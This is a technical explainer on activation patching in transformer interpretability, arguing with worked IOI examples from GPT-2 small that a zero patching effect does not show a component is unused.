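# Why a null patching effect does not show that a model component is unused

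## What patching measures and what a zero effect leaves open

Activation patching is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces the value computed by one part with the value that part computed on a different input, and records how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the part carries information that differs between the two inputs and affects the output. If the output doesn't change, it is often wrong to conclude that the network does not use the part. Sometimes the experiment could not have shown an effect, and sometimes the network had another way of reaching the same answer.

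### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for people with no background in the field. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and keeps one vector for every token position. This vector, called the residual stream, is a running sum. Every component adds its output to it, and every later component reads from it.

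Each layer adds to the sum twice. The attention heads add first. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and moves information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Researchers say the head "attends" to those positions. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a block of neurons, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

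Here, a component is any part of a model whose activation (the value it computes) an experimenter can replace. This includes more than attention heads and MLP layers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the options, from whole layers to single neurons to directions in activation space that don't line up with any single neuron. The running example is GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

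### One experiment, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how GPT-2 small performs one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper scores this by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and it ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

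One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure and sorted them into seven groups. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
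| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", find that following token and signal the repeat by this other route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the last token, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
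| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Help to supply the name once the name movers are gone (a mixed group: only four behave much like name movers) |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names and push their scores down |

Suppose the question is whether the model needs L8H6. A patching experiment then goes like this.

1. Run the clean prompt, the one about John and Mary, and note the logit difference.
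2. Run a corrupted prompt with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to", and save what every head computes. No name occurs twice here, so there is nothing to strike out. The score is still "Mary" minus "John", and since neither name is in the prompt it should sit near zero.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches L8H6, throw away the head's output and put in the saved one from the corrupted run. Everything before this point stays as it was, and everything after it recomputes from the altered residual stream.
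4. Note the new logit difference and subtract it from the one in step 1.
5. Repeat with many prompt pairs, average, and go on to the next head.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each of the 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs. Patching L8H6 reduced the margin by 1.21 logits on average, the largest reduction from any single head and about a third of the margin that Wang and colleagues had measured.

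Putting a corrupted value into a clean run is called noising. The reverse operation, denoising, puts a clean value into a corrupted run and checks whether the right answer comes back. Write $Y$ for the logit difference and $M$ for the component. The two patching effects are

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean},\ M \leftarrow \text{corrupted})$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(\text{corrupted},\ M \leftarrow \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})$$

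Both effects are positive when the component helps. Suppose the clean run scores 3.5 and the corrupted run scores 0.0. If the noised run scores 3.4, the noising effect is 0.1. If the denoised run scores 0.6, the denoising effect is 0.6. Some researchers divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so that 1 means the whole behaviour and 0 means none of it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, limits that reading to cases where the gap is positive and not too small.

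Noising is also called "resample ablation". Vaidvanathan and colleagues borrow their terms from causal statistics and call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not symmetric: noising tests whether the clean value was necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give very different results for the same component. In the measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the duplicate token head L3H0 has a noising effect of 0.544, the fifth largest of the 144 heads. Its denoising effect is 0.000, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.009, so someone who ran only the denoising experiment would have ruled it out. The head only passes a signal to later heads,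 and in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie those later heads have no "Mary" to copy, whatever signal they receive.

Ablation is an older and less precise method related to patching. It also overwrites an activation, but it aims to remove all of the activation's information, usually by substituting zero or an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues object to zero because it is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant offset. They found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced each activation with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the information that is constant across those sentences (that the head outputs some name) but removes the information that varies (which name).

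Ablating an activation removes all the information it carries. When a model is completing "The Colosseum is in", a single activation may carry the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that a location comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching lets the experimenter choose which of these to change. Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language, while values from "Il Colosseo è dentro" change the language but keep the landmark.

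So a zero patching effect and a zero ablation effect are different findings. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) states the difference precisely for a simplified one-block model in which the experimenter ablates by editing the weights. In that model, the patching effect depends on how much the component's value differs between the two prompts, while the ablation effect depends on the component's value on the prompt under test. Neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions.

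### From "no change" to "not used"

Researchers can often train a small classifier to read a fact off a model's activations, but as *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) explains in its case for patching, this shows only that the information is present. They use patching to find out whether the model relies on it. This makes it easy to draw the inference this report questions, that if patching a component changes nothing, the model does not use that component.

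People still take that step. Lincroft and colleagues teach it to beginners. Their example copies an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts towards "Paris", they write, the activation was sufficient to produce that answer; if the output is unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". Perhaps it was. It may also have been encoded right there *and* elsewhere, with the other copy winning, or it may have had an effect too small to alter the answer on the screen. (To be fair to them, they add that researchers sweep over many layers, positions and prompt pairs and do not rest on a single patch.)

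The same paper is more careful with a null result from its study of people, and a null patching effect deserves the same care. The study compared the paper's tool with an existing one on 61 non-experts and found no detectable difference in what the two groups had learned. The paper reports neither an advantage nor an equivalence, because the study could only have detected a difference above a certain size.

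The inference is also built into some software. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes how ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically, deletes every connection between components whose patching effect on the task metric falls below a threshold. The resulting diagram omits these connections, which implies that they are unused even though nobody says so explicitly. The paper also lists choices that affect such results and that experimenters often leave unstated, including the replacement value and the metric. Changing these choices can therefore move a connection across the threshold even when the network stays the same.

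*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer for tabular data. Two heads in the model's earliest layer focus their attention equally sharply, but ablating one has a large effect and ablating the other has almost none. The study concludes that sharp attention does not imply causal necessity. "Necessity" is the right word, because a near-zero effect from removing one head is evidence that the model could do without that head under those conditions. Readers could easily take it to mean that the head does nothing, which is a stronger claim.

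### Four things "unused" can mean

Part of the problem is that "the model does not use this component" can mean at least four different claims, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest interpretation of a zero effect is that the component was *not needed here, given everything else*. On these prompts, with all the other components free to respond, swapping the clean value for the corrupted one did not change the score. This interpretation does little more than restate the measurement, but it is still conditional. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, and that it has no definite meaning until one says what else is held fixed.

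A zero effect also doesn't support the stronger claim that the component is *not responsible for the difference between these two prompts*. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose the score is 3 if A or B carries the right name, and 0 if neither does. Noising A alone leaves the score at 3 because B is still clean, and the same holds for noising B alone. Both components therefore have a noising effect of zero, even though together they account for the entire behaviour. Among real heads, L9H9 comes close to this pattern, since denoising it restores 2.6 logits and noising it removes only 0.3. The second carrier doesn't have to be active from the start either, since later components can change what they contribute after the damage (self-repair).

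A still stronger claim is that the component has *no effect on this behaviour on any input*. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment. A small change can take a prompt outside that set. In the IOI task, Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the bottle of milk. The right answer is still "Mary", but now both names occur twice. The average logit difference falls from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scores the wrong name higher 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads, which attend mostly to the second "John" on ordinary prompts, now attend to the second "Mary" as well. Neither the standard prompts nor the corrupted ones give them occasion to do this, so a patching experiment on the standard sentences, however large, cannot show what a head does in this case. *From Approximation to Emergence*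 describes a successful patch as evidence of causal relevance "on the tested distribution", and an unsuccessful patch needs the same qualifier.

Finally, "unused" can mean *without effect on any behaviour*. An IOI experiment has almost no bearing on this, because a head can easily have a job that nobody has thought to test for. For example, researchers first described induction heads as heads that continue repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they help to predict B the next time A comes up. In the IOI circuit, they instead help to pass the position of the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads, which Wang and colleagues list among their surprises.

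A single null noising result supports at most the claim that the component was not needed in this setting, given everything else. The experiment held constant the kind of clean prompt, the kind of corrupted prompt, the score, and the clean starting state of every other component. To rule out responsibility for the difference between the prompts, one has to change the state of the other components. To rule out an effect on the behaviour in general, one has to change the inputs, and to rule out any effect at all, the score as well. A null denoising result doesn't establish even that the component was not needed, since L3H0 was needed despite having a denoising effect of zero.

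The modest claim also depends on the experiment's precision. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a noising effect of −0.024 ± 0.008 for L9H0, one of the backup name movers. With 1,000 prompt pairs, that is a small but real effect in the harmful direction. With ten pairs and the same spread, the interval would be ten times as wide, about ±0.08, and the experimenter would report a null.

Coarse outputs hide effects even more. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an intervention that almost never changed the generated text, so nearly all the measured effects on the text were exactly zero, with zero-width intervals. The study calls this quantization. The model always emits its top-scoring token, so a shift in the scores doesn't change the text until it is big enough to put a different token on top. The study explicitly declines to treat the zeros as showing equivalence, although they could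 be mistaken for very strong evidence of no effect.

A researcher who gets a null result should therefore check the measurement before drawing any conclusion about the network. The first things to check are whether the component's value differed between the two prompts, whether the patch was applied at the right token position and to a unit of the right size, and whether the metric could have moved. It also matters whether the number came from running the patched model or from a gradient-based estimate, and whether there was enough data to detect an effect large enough to matter. Most of these checks take little effort, and if any of them fails, there is no finding about the network to explain. If they all pass, the next question is whether other components made up for the loss or were already doing the same work.

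## Checking that the prompt pair changes what the component carries

A patch gives a component the value it computed on another prompt. If the component computed the same value on both prompts, the patched run is just the clean run over again:

$$M(\text{clean}) = M(\text{corrupted}) \;\Rightarrow\; Y(\text{clean},\ M \leftarrow \text{corrupted}) = Y(\text{clean})$$

The noising and denoising effects are then both exactly zero, however much the model depends on the component. Using more prompts of the same kind or a different score won't change this. Zhang and Nanda (2023) write in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that a head that the intervention leaves unaffected "will not show up on any metric".

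Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt keeps "Nobel" but replaces "Peace" with a random word, the head copies "Nobel" in both runs. Patching the head then has no effect, even though the network can't produce "Prize" without it. If the corrupted prompt replaces "Nobel" and keeps "Peace" instead, noising the same head stops the network from producing "Prize".

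In language models, activations are often exactly equal on the two prompts. Attention heads only bring in information from earlier positions, so every activation before the first differing token is identical in the two runs. For example, a corrupted IOI prompt that changes only the second "John" does not change any activation in "John and Mary went to the store".

### Measuring the distance first

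Near-equality is harder to notice, so it's worth measuring the distance between the two activations before looking at any patching effect. The raw distance means little, because some components write much longer vectors than others. A more useful number compares it with how much the component normally varies:

$$r = \frac{\lVert M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted}) \rVert}{\text{average of } \lVert M(u) - M(v) \rVert}$$

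Here $u$ and $v$ are unrelated prompts, preferably drawn from a wider range of text than the task uses. The experimenter computes $r$ at the position to be patched for every prompt pair and looks at the spread of the values.

Suppose a head's output typically differs by 10 units between unrelated prompts, but only by 0.2 units between the clean and corrupted prompts. Then $r$ is 0.02. If the logit difference falls by 0.3 for every unit the output moves, the patching effect is 0.06, which looks like nothing. A prompt pair that moved the head by its usual 10 units would give an effect of 3 logits, about the size of the whole IOI margin. (Real networks aren't linear over such distances, so this is only a rough guide.)

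Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from their clean values to their corrupted ones. The part of each head's effect that depends on the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

A null result is uninformative when $r$ is low, and it can still mislead when $r$ is high, because the vector may have moved a long way in a direction unrelated to the function in question. If a component hardly varies on any input, the numerator and denominator of $r$ are both close to zero, and patching in values from other prompts can't test the component. Ablation can, though it may remove only part of the signal.

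### What a change of name leaves in place

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which the model should complete with "Germany" and "America" respectively. Patching between these prompts finds components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden. It can't find components that represent that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer is a country, because both facts are true of both prompts.

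An MLP layer could add 4 to the logit of every country name whenever a politician's name precedes "is the leader of". Without this increase, the model might well continue with some other kind of word. But if both prompts have a politician's name before that phrase, the layer adds 4 in both runs, so patching this contribution from one run into the other has no effect.

To test the layer, an experimenter needs a pair of prompts with different kinds of answer. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" for a different fact. The landmark stays the same, but the attribute to be recalled changes. To test for "political leader", the answer to one prompt would have to be the name of somebody who leads something other than a country, such as a band.

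The price of holding so much constant is that a null covers only what changed.

### Five ways to corrupt one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list corruptions of the sentence about John and Mary, along with the property each one traces. The last column below is inferred from the roles of the heads in the IOI circuit and is not part of their list.

| Corrupted prompt | Property it traces | What a null says little about |
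|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The values of the names | Induction and duplicate token heads, as far as they carry only the position of the repeat |
| John and Mary … Mary | The value and the position of the answer | Previous token heads, which do their work before the prompts differ |
| Mary and John … Mary | The value of the answer, with its position fixed | Induction and duplicate token heads, as with Alice and Bob |
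| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name repeats at all | Previous token heads, whose input is again unchanged |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything that depends on the names | Components that respond to the rest of the sentence, such as the fact that a name should come next |

"Alice and Mary … John" also removes the repetition, but it changes the first name, so the previous token heads now carry something different. An experimenter who thinks of both versions as "the prompt without a repeated name" could get a null effect for L4H11 from one and a real effect from the other.

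Whether the induction heads appear important can depend on the corrupted prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by noising effect. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, all four induction heads are in the top 26 (the size of the published circuit), and L5H5 ranks second with an effect of 1.08 logits. With the two names swapped instead, all four fall outside the top 26. This is probably because the first name is still the one that repeats when John and Mary trade places throughout, so the induction heads pass on the same position.

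A result from Zhang and Nanda fits this explanation. They changed only the second "John" to "Mary", so that the second name was repeated instead of the first, and L5H5 had a prominent effect. The comparison is imperfect because they used denoising and counted a head as detected only if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. Still, both corrupted prompts use only the names John and Mary, and L5H5 is prominent with only one of them.

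Running the experiment in both directions would not have exposed the problem. With the swapped names, noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 for three unrelated names. That agreement mostly reflects how similar the two prompts are, so it could falsely reassure a researcher.

No single corruption revealed every group of heads in Zhang and Nanda's tests either. Changing the second "John" missed two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L10H0, whichever score they used. When they replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, denoising scored by logit difference found all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads.

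The distance check would probably not have caught this last failure. No name repeats in "Alice and Bob … John", so the S-inhibition heads should carry a different signal than on the clean prompt. But, as with L3H0, denoising puts the clean signal into a run that has no "Mary" to copy. Patching can show an effect only if the component's signal differs between the two prompts and the rest of the prompt allows that difference to affect the output.

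### Queries that do not differ

The same problem arises inside a single attention head. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the head copies value vectors mostly from the positions with high weight. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat queries, keys and values as separate components. They note that queries may have negligible patching effects compared with keys and values because the query doesn't differ across the prompt pair. They therefore include the head's output as a component too.

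In one of their prompt pairs, the clean prompt gives "City: Barcelona" and then "Country:", and the corrupted prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing. A head that fetches the city name needs much the same query at the end of both prompts, because in both the query has to match a city. The keys and values at the city's position differ, so patching those may have a large effect while patching the query has almost none. That would not show that the query plays no part in finding the city.

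Their fast gradient-based estimate is not an independent check on this. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by a gradient, so it is also zero when the difference is zero.

### Corruption that is too weak

Some experimenters add Gaussian noise to the embedding of a key token (the vector that enters the first layer) instead of writing a second prompt. They use the noisy input as the corrupted prompt for denoising. The noise's standard deviation is usually three times that of the token embeddings.

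The difficulty is that the model may still get the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise only slightly weaker than the original recipe can leave the correct completion in place. Even at the usual strength, the damage can be partial. Zhang and Nanda measured the probability that GPT-2 small gives to the right name in IOI sentences:

| Input | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|
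| Clean sentence | 0.481 |
| Gaussian noise on the second "John" | 0.129 |
| Second "John" changed to "Mary" | 0.03 |
| Three unrelated names | 0.0005 |

Denoising can recover only the part of the score that the corruption removed. Suppose the clean score is 3.5 and weak noise lowers it to 3.2. Restoring the entire model then recovers 0.3, and if five heads contribute equally, restoring each one recovers 0.06. If the corruption had lowered the score to zero, restoring each head would have recovered 0.7. Before interpreting a null from denoising, a researcher should check that the clean and corrupted runs differ substantially in score.

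Adding more noise is an imperfect solution because noise also disturbs parts of the model that the experimenter did not mean to change. On clean sentences, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads to their clean values. This recovered all of the lost logit difference when the corruption was a changed name, but only about half when it was noise. The same heads look about half as important under noise because the noise also disrupts the components that depend on them.

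Patching can detect a head with one kind of corruption and miss it entirely with another. In a second task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda detected head L8H11 with all three of their scores when the corrupted prompt replaced 45 with 01. Earlier studies of the task had also found this head. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the 45 instead, they did not detect the head with any of the three scores.

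Noise doesn't always hide a component's effect, though. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on factual questions, adding noise to tokens produced peak effects two to five times as high as replacing them did. They still recommend replacing tokens wherever possible, mainly because replacing a name gives the model an ordinary sentence, while noise gives it an input unlike anything in its training.

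### Components that act only on other inputs

A component may also have the same value on both prompts because neither prompt activates it. A neuron that responds only to dates will output close to zero on both "John and Mary" and "Alice and Bob". The baseline for $r$ should therefore include ordinary text. If $u$ and $v$ were also IOI sentences, the neuron would seem never to vary, even though it is only inactive on this task.

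Even within a single task, one set of sentences may not exercise everything the model uses. Several recent studies test this by searching for circuits (the sets of components and connections that carry out a task) on differently worded prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the most important connections separately for each of 1,000 sentences that test the same task but follow different templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small ("The book on the table" should lead to a singular verb), the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The circuits for IOI and the year task also depended on the template. The study scores connections with gradients and keeps those above a cut-off, so part of the disagreement could come from small score changes that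 push a connection across the cut-off.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used a test that bears more directly on null results. They found a circuit on one variant of a task, replaced everything outside it with corrupted values, and checked how well the model performed on another variant. Across four tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. So in 93 pairs, at least one circuit left out something the other variant needed. For IOI in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions.

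Even when neither circuit worked on the other variant, the median overlap was 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). For one task, continuing a repeated sequence, each circuit in every pair worked on the other variant. This suggests that variants often share many connections, but the ones they don't share can affect whether a circuit for one variant works on another.

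The size of the wording change seems to matter. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text, and compares their circuits before and after the rating instruction is reworded. In one case the two circuits shared 74.9% of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset, with identical wording, shared only 65–70%, so rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than using different data did. Rai and colleagues made larger changes, such as adding a third person to the IOI sentence.

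Sometimes a component matters on the original prompt, but only a paraphrase reveals it. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes an IOI sentence for which a standard search failed to find a small circuit that reproduces GPT-2 small's answer. Searches on paraphrases found small circuits that did reproduce the answer to the original sentence. A null result on one sentence can therefore come from a failed search rather than an unused component.

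### Choosing the corrupted prompts

How much the corrupted prompt should differ from the original depends on the purpose of the experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend broad variation for confirming a circuit and narrow variation for working out what a component tracks. They add that narrow variation makes noising less sensitive, so a null result from noising with a narrow pair is especially suspect.

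But a contrast can also be too broad. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searches the model Gemma-2-2B for components specific to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, by comparing sycophantic multiple-choice prompts with a contrasting set. The search failed completely when the contrasting set was ordinary web or encyclopedia text, because that text didn't share the multiple-choice format and the comparison could no longer isolate sycophancy. For a toxicity task, unrelated text worked reasonably well. This is a search for features to steer with rather than a patching experiment, but a broad corruption in patching should likewise vary the content of the task and keep its format.

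A workable procedure, with IOI as the example, looks like this.

1. List the variables that the task depends on. For IOI these include which names occur, whether one of them repeats, whether the repeated name comes first or second, and the wording of the sentence.
2. Write one corrupted prompt for each variable and hold the others fixed as far as possible. "Mary and John … John", for instance, moves the repeated name to second place without changing either name or the right answer. This pair should expose the induction heads that a full swap hides.
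3. Add a broad corruption that changes all the names, such as "Alice and Bob … Charlie", and repeat the main comparisons with several sentence templates.
4. For every pair, measure $r$ for the component at the position to be patched. If the experiment uses denoising, also check that the corruption lowers the score substantially.
5. Run the patches, and report each null together with the variables that changed.

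If L5H5 showed no effect under a full swap of the names, the result could be reported as "Noising L5H5 had no detectable effect when the names changed and the position of the repeated name did not." This null result covers the identity of the names, but not the position of the repeated name, whether a name is repeated at all, or any other sentence template.

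## Checking the token position and the size of the patched unit

A transformer keeps a separate residual stream for every token, and a fact can be represented at one token in the early layers and at another in the later ones. A null effect from patching the wrong token, or the right token in the wrong layer, is therefore little evidence about what the component does. The size of the patched unit can also produce a null effect. A single neuron may contribute too little to a function for patching it to have a measurable effect, and the contributions within a whole layer may cancel out.

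### The right head at the wrong token

The corrupted prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie has no repeated name for the duplicate token head L0H1 to signal. The head's output at the position of the second "John" therefore changes, which affects the later S-inhibition heads.

An experimenter might instead patch L0H1 at the last token, because the model makes its prediction there. The last token is "to", which also occurs earlier, in "went to the store". If L0H1 responds to it at all, it signals on both prompts that "to" is a repeat. The patch then replaces the head's output with a nearly identical one, so the effect is about zero.

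Most IOI heads matter at just one token. The duplicate token and induction heads matter at the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads and name movers matter at the last token. An experimenter who doesn't know the right token can patch a head at all positions at once, as Zhang and Nanda did in their IOI tests.

Prompts of different lengths cause a related mistake. In the clean prompt, the second "John" is the ninth token. If the first name in the corrupted prompt takes two tokens instead of one, the ninth token there is the full stop, so a patch at position nine inserts a vector from the wrong token.

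### The right token in the wrong layer

The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. If the experimenter replaces the residual stream at the second "John" as it enters layer 5, all four heads read the corrupted signal. If the experimenter replaces it as it enters layer 9, the heads have already read the clean signal, so the patch should have almost no effect. Replacing it after the last layer has exactly zero effect, because the model computes the next token from the last position only.

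*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measured this fading in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model. The first prompt is a film review that ends "This movie is", and the second changes one adjective and one verb to make the review negative. Compared with changing both words, patching the verb's residual stream moves the answer about half as far at layer 2 but only 9% as far at layer 10, because the later layers take most of the information they use from other positions.

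Patching at the last token can mislead in the same way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched between IOI sentences that begin "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". Both continue with "John", so the right answer is "Mary" in each. Replacing the residual stream at the last token after layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 123.6% of its clean value, so on average the wrong name had the higher logit. In effect, the patched vector directs the name movers to the first name instead of the second, and the first name in the sentence being completed is "John".

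Suppose the experimenter makes the same patch after layer 11. The patched run now ends with the other prompt's final vector, which also favours "Mary". The effect is close to zero, even though the token and the prompt pair are the same as before.

### Sweeping over layers and positions

The experimenter can catch both errors by patching the residual stream at each token in each layer. With 15 tokens in the sentence about John and Mary and 12 layers in GPT-2 small, this takes 180 patched runs per prompt pair. The table shows the expected pattern when the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John" to "Mary". The first and last rows are exact, and the middle rows follow from which layers contain the IOI heads.

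| Residual stream patched | At the second "John" | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Entering layer 0 | The whole gap between the two prompts | Exactly zero |
| Entering layer 7 | Most of the gap | Little |
| Entering layer 9 | Little | Most of the gap |
| After layer 11 | Exactly zero | The whole gap |

The full sweep shows that the information was at the second "John" in earlier layers and had moved to the last token by layer 9. The zero effect at the second "John" in layer 9 therefore doesn't mean that this token is unimportant. The sweep also narrows the search for heads, since whatever moved the information must be in layers 7 and 8.

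The sweep also provides a way to test the code. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing the residual stream at *all* positions of one layer must reproduce the other prompt's output exactly, provided the two prompts have the same length and their positions line up. If it doesn't, the code is probably patching the wrong place, and its null results are uninformative.

### When effects at different positions cancel

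Many studies give each component a single score for the whole sentence, either by patching it at every token at once or by adding up separate scores for each token. Suppose corrupting a head's output at the second "John" lowers the logit difference by 0.5, while corrupting it at the last token raises it by 0.5. If the effects add, the total is zero. Averaging can hide an effect even without cancellation. If a component has an effect of 0.6 logits at one of 15 tokens and none at the others, the average is only 0.04.

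Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested how much this matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. They scored every connection between components at every position and ranked the connections in two ways. One ranking summed the absolute values of the scores, so positive and negative scores could not cancel. The other added the signed scores across the positions of each sentence, then summed the absolute values of those totals over sentences. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data.

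| Share of connections kept | Difference between the two rankings | Difference in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

About one in six of the top connections drops off the list when positive and negative scores can cancel, far more than a change of data would explain. But the scores are gradient estimates, and the experiment doesn't show how many of these connections would have a null effect under exact patching.

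Haklay and colleagues also found the opposite error, where a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They address this by letting a circuit include a connection at some positions but not others. On the year task, these circuits matched the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that don't distinguish between positions, with far fewer connections.

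For sentences of varying length, they group tokens by role, so "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. But they still add up the scores within each group, so effects inside a long phrase could cancel too.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports milder cancellation on a task with repeated text. Across five models, adding the signed scores over positions kept 87–93% of their total size. This is consistent with the larger cancellation reported for IOI because it is an average over the whole network. A 10% loss overall could come from a few connections whose scores cancel completely, even if most connections have no cancellation.

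### Units that are too small

Suppose a layer has 50 neurons that each add 0.04 logits to the right answer, and the experimenter ignores every effect below 0.1. Patching the neurons one at a time would miss all 50, but patching them together would show an effect of 2 logits, more than half of the usual IOI margin.

Patching the whole layer would reveal the 2-logit effect, but finding the neurons responsible is harder. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If the experimenter keeps splitting them at random into equal groups, a group of 192 contains about three of the 50 responsible neurons and shows an effect of 0.12. The next split gives groups of 96 with an effect of about 0.06, which is below the threshold again. A better method is to rank the neurons by their individual effects, however small, and patch the top 50 together. This requires enough data to distinguish 0.04 from zero,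 or at least to get the order roughly right.

Effects don't always add up this neatly. Zhang and Nanda tested this on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They corrupted the subject of each question with noise, restored the clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and measured the probability of the right answer. They first restored each layer alone, then windows of neighbouring layers together.

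| Layers in the window | Peak effect of the window, relative to the peak of the summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

If the layers' small effects added together, all three ratios would be 1. With a ratio of 1.75, five layers whose separate effects sum to 0.10 would have a joint effect of 0.175. Even the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak when the experimenter patched one layer at a time.

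Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. The layers may together carry out a step that none can do alone. Or, when only one layer is clean, corrupted signals from its neighbours may interfere with its contribution, and restoring the neighbours stops the interference. In either case, the effect of patching a window is little evidence of what the middle layer does by itself. They advise patching single layers first, and patching windows when the individual effects are small.

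An attention head can also be too small a unit to patch. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small for the signal that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They trained a direction to carry this signal, patched it, and measured how often the model's answer changed as it should if the position had been swapped. The rate was about 48% for the combined attention output of layer 8 and 0% for each individual head in that layer.

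One of those heads is L8H6, which has the largest noising effect in the model. It scored zero because the score counts only changed answers, and one head's share of the signal is too small to change an answer. Even patching L8H6 and L8H10 together changed fewer than 20% of answers.

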